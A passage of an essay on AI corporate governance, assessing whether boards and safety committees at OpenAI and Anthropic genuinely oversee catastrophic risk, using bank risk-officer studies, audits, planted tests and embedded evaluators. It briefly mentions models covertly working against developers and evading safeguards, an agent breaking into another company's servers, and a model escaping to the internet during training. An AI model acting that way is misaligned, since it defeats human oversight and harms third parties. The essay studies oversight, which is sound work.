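Banks chose their 2006 reporting lines before the 2008 losses, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation. A hidden common cause is harder to exclude. A cautious bank may both give its risk officer a line to the board and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the reporting line reflects the bank's caution but does not itself reduce losses. Aebi and colleagues had no good statistical method for correcting for this. They did control for how badly each bank had done in the 1998 crisis, a rough measure of its appetite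 for risk, and the result held.

A direct reporting line from safety staff to directors may help an outsider judge a board even if the line itself does no good. If cautious companies choose to have one and reckless companies don't, it helps tell them apart, at least until a law or a rating scheme makes every company adopt it.

Several features that usually count as good governance did not help the banks. Those with more independent directors, or more directors who had been executives in finance, did no better in the crisis and did worse in some comparisons. Having a board risk committee made no difference by itself. When Aebi and colleagues also accounted for how often the committee met, having one was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a bank did better with a committee than without one only if the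 committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. Only about 20 of the 85 banks had a risk committee, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the risk officer's standing instead of the reporting line. Their index covers 72 large bank holding companies and combines six facts:

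- whether the bank had a risk officer
- whether the officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They compared the index with tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average across their sample was 4.7%. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was about 13% lower the next year, which would reduce a fall of 4.7% to one of about 4.1%. A comparison that did not allow for fixed differences between banks found a reduction of only about 5%.

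A bank that becomes more cautious might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, without the first causing the second. Ellul and Yerramilli thought this probably happened, although their further tests suggested that it could not explain all of their results. In 1994, 40% of the banks they studied had a risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished any bank from another. But in 2009 the risk officer was among the five best-paid people at fewer than half of the banks. The equivalent question at an AI developer might be whether the head of safety has the pay and rank of the head of product.

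### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used the law as a natural experiment on 94 banks. They compared banks that had to make changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committees nor the risk officers had a clear effect on risk. One comparison weakly suggested that appointing a risk officer had increased risk.

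This is better evidence about cause and effect than the two earlier studies provide, but on a narrower question. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could tell whether a bank had a risk officer, but not whether the officer actually reported to the committee. Banks that appoint a risk officer only because the law requires it are the most likely to treat the job as a formality. Risk also fell at banks generally after the law passed, so the law's other rules may have hidden a small effect.

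They also cite two earlier studies with discouraging results. Hines and Peters concluded that risk committees had a largely symbolic effect when financial companies set them up voluntarily. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a risk officer, which the researchers attributed to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. Staff at an AI developer might likewise take more risks once the company has a safety committee.

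The bank studies therefore give us reason to ask whom an AI developer's safety staff answer to and how senior they are, but little reason to be impressed that a committee exists. Even this lesson may not carry over fully to AI, because share prices measure investors' losses and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. Aebi and colleagues also warned that a strong risk officer may reduce profits in normal years, which gives investors a reason to discourage the arrangement until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

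### OpenAI's committee has rights but no known staff

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could only presume that OpenAI was letting Zico Kolter, chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), exercise his right to observe board meetings, because there was no public confirmation. Even if Kolter attends every meeting, he would need to talk to the people who run the safety tests to find out what management leaves out.

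The company must provide the foundation with staff and resources at no charge, under an agreement that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain found that the foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but found no public evidence that anyone was dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the committee's job. But a foundation that saw itself that way would be unlikely to hire investigators.

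The committee may have help that outsiders don't know about, such as employees on loan from the company. These employees could gather information for the committee, but if they later returned to their old jobs, the managers they had investigated would decide their pay.

That month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

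OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano appears to meet that requirement. Filling the seat is weak evidence, because a ceremonial board would have had to fill it too. The choice of Christiano is more informative, because a company that wanted a quiet committee could have picked someone less likely to challenge it than a specialist known for taking catastrophic risk seriously. Christiano can also read raw test results and notice questions that are missing from a summary.

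Directors with a background in finance did not protect the banks, which is a reason for some caution about expertise. But those directors had mostly learned how to run a bank, while Christiano's career has been about what could go wrong with AI. A bigger limitation is that he is keeping his government role, which leaves him less time for the committee, and one knowledgeable director can't replace a staff.

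### Who at OpenAI would the directors ask?

A right to question employees is most useful when directors know who is responsible for each danger. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and wrote that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

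The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers. The accounts differ mostly on whether those people still form a team. Constantin worried that no single team now "holds the whole picture", while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does.

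Under this structure, a director on the SSC with a question about biological weapons can go straight to the person who knows most about them. But some dangers fall under more than one leader. If an agent that is automating AI research breaks into another company's servers, the cybersecurity leader and the self-improvement leader might each assume that the other is handling it. And if the leaders can reach the directors only through Jain, one manager decides what the committee hears. Neither account mentions whether the leaders can approach the committee themselves, or whether the committee had any say in the reorganisation. If its members first learned of the change from the Financial Times, they would have a serious access problem.

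### Anthropic's briefings for its trustees

Anthropic has put more of its arrangements in writing. On April 29, 2026, it revised its safety framework to require regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The revision also let the trustees request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the briefings to cover model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses.

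The policy does not define "regularly", and it does not specify who gives the briefings or whether trustees can meet with safety staff without executives present. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give the briefings, the trustees will hear from the two people who approve the risk reports.

The rules for those reports are more promising. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The company asks staff to criticize each draft, including any weak methods or missing evidence. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved the report, they must promptly send it to the directors and the trustees, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The directors therefore receive staff objections even if they didn't know there were any. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, so giving the directors a more favorable version would be risky.

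But the directors and trustees usually receive all this after the executives have decided. The policy requires their approval only when the decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create. In every other case they would have to reverse a decision, which is harder than withholding approval.

The board also gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, including reports that the company could not substantiate. Including those is sensible, because the company could otherwise keep a complaint from the board by calling it unfounded.

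### The case for internal auditors

Most listed companies already have internal auditors, who could do some of this work. They are usually employees, but they report to the board instead of senior management, and they check whether the company's controls work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should use internal auditors for catastrophic risk. In the standard model, the people who build and sell products have the first responsibility for managing risk. Specialists in areas such as compliance and security help and challenge them. The auditors check the work of both groups for the board. Schuett expects auditors to find ineffective safeguards, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and offer whistleblowers someone to talk to.

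Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compared what auditors could examine:

| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests detect dangerous abilities? | Quickly | High | High |
| The systems around it | Do monitoring and access controls work? | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
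| Governance | Do warnings reach the people who can act on them? | Slowly | Low | Low |

An audit of systems might have exposed OpenAI's monitoring gap before July 2026. The auditor would only have had to compare a list of the tests in progress with a list of those with monitors running, without judging how dangerous the models were. This check looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, but auditors routinely confirm that controls are switched on.

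Audits also take up safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year could miss three releases, and more frequent visits would cause more disruption. Letting auditors read code and test results also increases the number of people a spy could steal secrets from. One compromise is to employ a head of audit who brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see.

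Auditors' independence is harder to arrange. Schuett warns that senior management can capture the auditors, and that auditors may be unable to recognise bad practices. An auditor who hopes for a promotion into another department has a reason to go easy on the executive who runs it. Schuett cites research linking internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger financial controls, but no comparable evidence exists for catastrophes, which are too rare to study in the same way.

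### Signs that people use their access

A company can quickly add a reporting line to a committee's charter, so having one is weak evidence of genuine oversight. If 90 in 100 genuine boards and 75 in 100 ceremonial ones have a formal route to the safety staff, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Using the route is harder to fake, because employees who go to the directors risk annoying their managers, and directors who ask awkward questions risk annoying the chief executive.

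The committee's calendar is a good place to look first. Suppose safety staff call at least one meeting with directors in a year at 50 in 100 companies with genuine boards and 5 in 100 with ceremonial ones (these figures, like the others here, are invented). A year with such a meeting then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a genuine board. A year without one has a ratio of about 0.5, which is only weak evidence against, because staff may have had nothing urgent to raise. If they called a meeting every fortnight, that would suggest that managers were not dealing with problems themselves.

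Minutes can show whether directors ask about things that management did not present to them. Anybody can ask "How confident are we in these results?" about any slide, but a director who asks why the monitors were off during a particular test must have heard about that test somewhere. If it was in neither the board papers nor the news, the source was probably a member of staff.

Too much direct access could backfire. If colleagues come to see the head of safety as the board's informant, they may stop mentioning problems, and the directors will then learn little from talking to the head of safety. Directors may also misread a raw test result that a manager could have explained. A sensible director checks a worrying report with management before acting on it, as long as that doesn't expose the person who made it. One of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 says he had discussed his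 work with board members, so contact with directors may not protect an employee.

Direct access is most informative when directors know an unwelcome fact before management tells them. Suppose staff discover that a safeguard fails and the next board papers leave this out. If some director would know within a month at 60 in 100 genuine boards and 10 in 100 ceremonial ones, such knowledge is six times as likely at a genuine board, a ratio of 6. To use this evidence, an assessor has to know when and how the director found out. Direct access worked if the director heard about the failure from a researcher on Monday and from the chief executive on Friday, but not if the director learned of it from a newspaper.

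## Can a board's oversight be tested directly, and who could see the results?

Outsiders can learn from a delayed release, a dispute or a private warning only after one occurs. An assessor could instead set up a test and watch what the directors do. Other industries have done this for decades, in at least four ways. No AI developer has publicly reported trying the first three on its directors. Outsiders have tried the fourth only informally, by comparing written promises with the companies' later actions.

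### A simulated crisis

An assessor could test a board with a scenario in which a model has reached the internet during training and nobody knows what it has done there. Directors get the call on a Friday evening and have three hours to decide what to do, with incomplete facts and a chief executive who wants to continue. The assessor records what they ask, whom they call, what they order and whether anyone could carry out the order. The exercise might show that a committee with a clear legal right to halt a model doesn't know which engineer can stop a training run at night.

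The exercise is more useful with two versions. Half the directors receive evidence that calls for a halt, while the other half, in a separate room, receive evidence that the alarm was false. If oversight is genuine, the two groups should usually reach different decisions. If both order a halt, the directors may just be acting strict because someone is watching. Small groups can also disagree by chance, so a single exercise would provide only weak evidence.

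Nuclear plants have the longest experience with such exercises. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American plants have had to rehearse an emergency with state and local authorities, normally every two years. Staff have 15 minutes to classify the emergency and another 15 to notify the authorities. A plant that gets fewer than 90% of these steps right over two years faces extra scrutiny. Plants nearly always reach 90%, which could reflect real skill or practice at passing. In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to vary their scenarios, because staff who knew what was coming could respond before the evidence called for it.

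Bank stress tests examine balance sheets more than directors, but they show how much a result depends on the scenario. In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Likewise, an AI board's success in a mild scenario would justify little confidence in its oversight. The American tests also examined how banks planned. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan, even though the bank had enough capital to pass, because the Fed doubted that Citigroup could project losses across its global business.

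### A planted problem

Covert tests can reveal failures that nobody would find by reading a procedures manual. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover government testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

A similar test could show whether bad news reaches a board. On day 0, a tester gives a safety engineer evidence that a safeguard against biological misuse fails when users phrase their requests in a certain way. The company plans to release the model in six weeks. The flaw exists only in a copy made for the test, so nobody is in danger. Only the tester and one director, who does not sit on the safety committee, know about the test.

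Under criteria the tester wrote down in advance, the finding reaches the committee only if a member receives, within ten days, a message that names the safeguard, the model and the release date. "Further testing is under way" would not count. At OpenAI, the finding might pass from the engineer to a team leader, the Safety Advisory Group, senior management and finally the SSC. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* tells managers to "promptly escalate issues", and the ten-day limit makes "promptly" measurable. The tester logs every handover, gives the committee a few days to respond, and then reveals the test before anyone delays a real release.

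The percentages below are invented, and each row starts from an even chance that oversight is genuine.

| Result | If genuine | If ceremonial | Likelihood ratio | Probability of genuine oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time, and the committee demands a change | 56% | 5% | 11.2 | 92% |
| Arrives in time, and the committee changes nothing | 14% | 20% | 0.7 | 41% |
| Arrives late or watered down | 15% | 25% | 0.6 | 38% |
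| Never arrives | 15% | 50% | 0.3 | 23% |

The second row is a failure by the directors. In the last two rows the fault lies mainly in the reporting chain, and the log would show where the finding stopped. A single failure shouldn't be enough to condemn anyone, since on these figures a genuine board falls short of the top row 44% of the time. Falling short in three separate tests would be much stronger evidence against a board, because the chance of that is about 9% for a genuine board and 86% for a ceremonial one.

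A planted test reveals little about a board if people often recognise the plant. The Houston Forensic Science Center mixed 973 fake samples into its analysts' ordinary work between 2015 and 2018. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundley et al., 2020) reports that analysts completed 901 of these and recognised 51, or about 6%. If people at an AI developer also recognised 6% of plants, and a recognised plant got a perfect response 95% of the time whatever the board was like, the ratio for the top row would drop from 11.2 to 5.6. If rehearsal and gossip let them recognise 60%, the ratio would drop to 1.3, and a pass would be very weak evidence about the board.

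A failed test is still informative, though, even when people recognise some of the plants, because a company that fails a test it half expected still has a problem. Falling short of the top row has a ratio of 0.46 if people recognise none of the plants and 0.50 if they recognise 60%.

False alarms may also lead staff to treat real ones as drills. The tester should plant few of them, reveal each one quickly and never run one during a real incident.

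### Old decisions with the ending removed

Outside reviewers could also examine a random sample of past releases, which they would draw from the complete list. An assistant would first remove the directors' decision, everything written afterwards and as many identifying details as possible from the records. Each reviewer would write down whether they would release the model, delay it or ask for more information before seeing what the directors did.

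Hiding the outcome from reviewers would at present mostly keep them from judging boards too favorably, because every release so far has ended without a catastrophe and even a reckless approval looks fine. Most people think of it as protecting directors from unfairly harsh judgment, given what experiments on hindsight have found.

Scientific journals have tried something similar with Registered Reports, in which reviewers accept or reject a study before anyone knows its results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. The gap suggests that knowing the results strongly affects what gets published, though some of it may come from differences in the hypotheses.

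Reviewers of an AI board would have two extra difficulties. First, they would recognise a famous model from its test scores, so the assistant would need to mix in files with altered facts. Second, a board's file contains only what reached the board, so the directors' decision might look excellent even if a warning had stopped two levels below them. Reviewers should therefore get a second file afterwards, showing what the staff knew on the same date, and compare the two.

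### Conditions written in advance

Before a release, directors could write down what would make them stop it or later withdraw the model. To be usable, each condition needs a measurement, a limit, a deadline and a person who must act. Medical trials work this way. In 2002 the monitoring board of an American trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women recommended ending it early because the results for breast cancer had crossed a limit set before the trial began.

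Forecasts can test whether directors understand the company's risks. Catastrophes are too rare to score, but directors could estimate the chance that outsiders will defeat a safeguard within 90 days, or that an agent will leave its test environment. These forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose directors give 20 such events a 10% chance each, and six happen. Their score is 0.25, the same as if they had answered 50% every time. Directors should write their forecasts before seeing management's, so that the score measures their own understanding.

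Someone has to compare what was reported with what was promised. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against the outcomes researchers had promised to report. Only nine matched perfectly, and researchers had added 357 new outcomes without disclosing it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard it is to keep a condition fixed. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed a trivial lapse, having finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. On February 10, 2026, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. Two weeks later, Anthropic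 rewrote the policy and replaced that threshold with a higher one.

The rewrite also dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund give the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and because crossing a threshold had burdensome consequences, the company had an incentive not to admit crossing one. They concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep. That is a fair defence of the policy, but moving a limit as a model approaches it also makes the limit less useful as a test of the board's oversight. To its credit, Anthropic publishes every version, so outsiders can see the change, though not what its directors asked before approving it.

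### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks the internal governance practices that ensure the frameworks are followed. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in it. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from models in internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain either through a records request. No provision requires a developer to publish what its directors saw or decided.

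A developer also chooses what goes into the framework it must follow. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. That framework omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold, so SB 53 does not clearly enforce the stop condition that matters most to a safety committee.

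The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, has more provisions on boards. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, for example to a board committee, and to give whoever holds it enough resources. The code also suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. But signatories send their detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which must protect confidential information. They publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

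Investigators can demand a company's internal documents. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard of OpenAI's first year under its agreements with the states. The commission may never publish those documents.

### OpenAI's annual report

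OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware also require its for-profit company to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. The first report had not appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, and apparently still had not by early December, so how it will treat the SSC is unknown.

Not For Private Gain asks for the report to quote the contract that gives the committee its approval right, because OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It also asks for the foundation board's written resolution on the committee's authority, the dates of any halts or delays, and figures for its budget and staff. Finally, it asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

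But a report on "progress towards the mission" could also be entirely about grants and scientific breakthroughs. A company writing about itself would probably include a flattering paragraph on its safety committee either way, so readers would learn much only from dates, numbers and refusals.

### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the company has heavily redacted the report and the model is "highly capable". Williams and Freund call that a very high bar, since such a model could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. In other cases, they wrote, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now also request a review, and a request that management did not want would be good evidence that the trustees are paying attention.

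Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is encouraging, though the public cannot know how many reviews a company has vetoed.

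Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who can follow decisions about how models are built and released, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Such evaluators could see whether a warning changed a release plan. Neither announcement mentions attending board meetings or reading the minutes.

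### May OpenAI's embedded assessors examine the board?

On November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would assess its safety work from inside. None of their published assignments covers the directors:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
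- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for assessors to examine companies' oversight practices as well as their models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended starting with three more technical subjects: monitoring of AI agents, controls on what agents can do, and alignment.

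The access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)). That rule would cover an engineer's remark that a warning never reached the committee. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for a definite finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited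 Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

Even so, one of these pilots could test the SSC by accident. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. If Transluce finds a serious weakness, the committee will learn of it on a known date from a source outside management. Its response will be evidence of how well it oversees risk, much as with a planted finding, except that the problem will be real and nobody will have rehearsed the response.

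Outsiders may not see that evidence. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, so outsiders might be able to tell if the committee ruled against management. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it has not promised to report how the committee responds. OpenAI could fix this with little effort by letting each assessor state when the committee received its findings, whether it replied and whether anything changed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole approach may achieve little if findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

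### Privilege, secrecy and dependence

Lawyers have good reason to dislike such tests, because a director who fails one then knows that the reporting system has a gap, and knowingly leaving a gap is close to what Delaware's courts punish. A company might therefore have its lawyers run the test and keep the report under legal privilege, which protects communications made to get legal advice. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as the date a message arrived, but a company need not volunteer those either. Since 2006, federal law has partly solved this problem for banks by letting them show privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, but AI developers have no clear equivalent.

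Minutes are a weaker source than a tester's log of times and messages, because the people who write minutes expect lawyers to read them. Security is a reason to hide the content of a test, but seldom its result. An attacker would learn nothing useful from "The finding arrived on day six and the committee ordered a repeat test." OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a software flaw, and would be for a failed board test if the published account still gave the original result.

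The assessors' dependence on the company is harder to solve. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a small network of evaluators who share funders and former employers with the companies they assess. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard doesn't cover pending job offers and can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will end its access. Shared backgrounds don't prove bias, and few people outside this network have the necessary skills. METR's work on Anthropic has already produced unwelcome findings, including a November report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. NPR credited that report with raising alarm in the field.

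Evaluators' commercial ties to AI companies are a more obvious problem. The forum's letter says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

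These conflicts would matter even more in a test of directors, because directors can end the tester's contract if the results embarrass them. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, the model for embedded evaluators, work for the government, which moves them to another site after at most seven years. Under present arrangements, an attorney general could come closest to this independence by choosing the tester and billing the company, as California's can already do with experts on a change of control at OpenAI.
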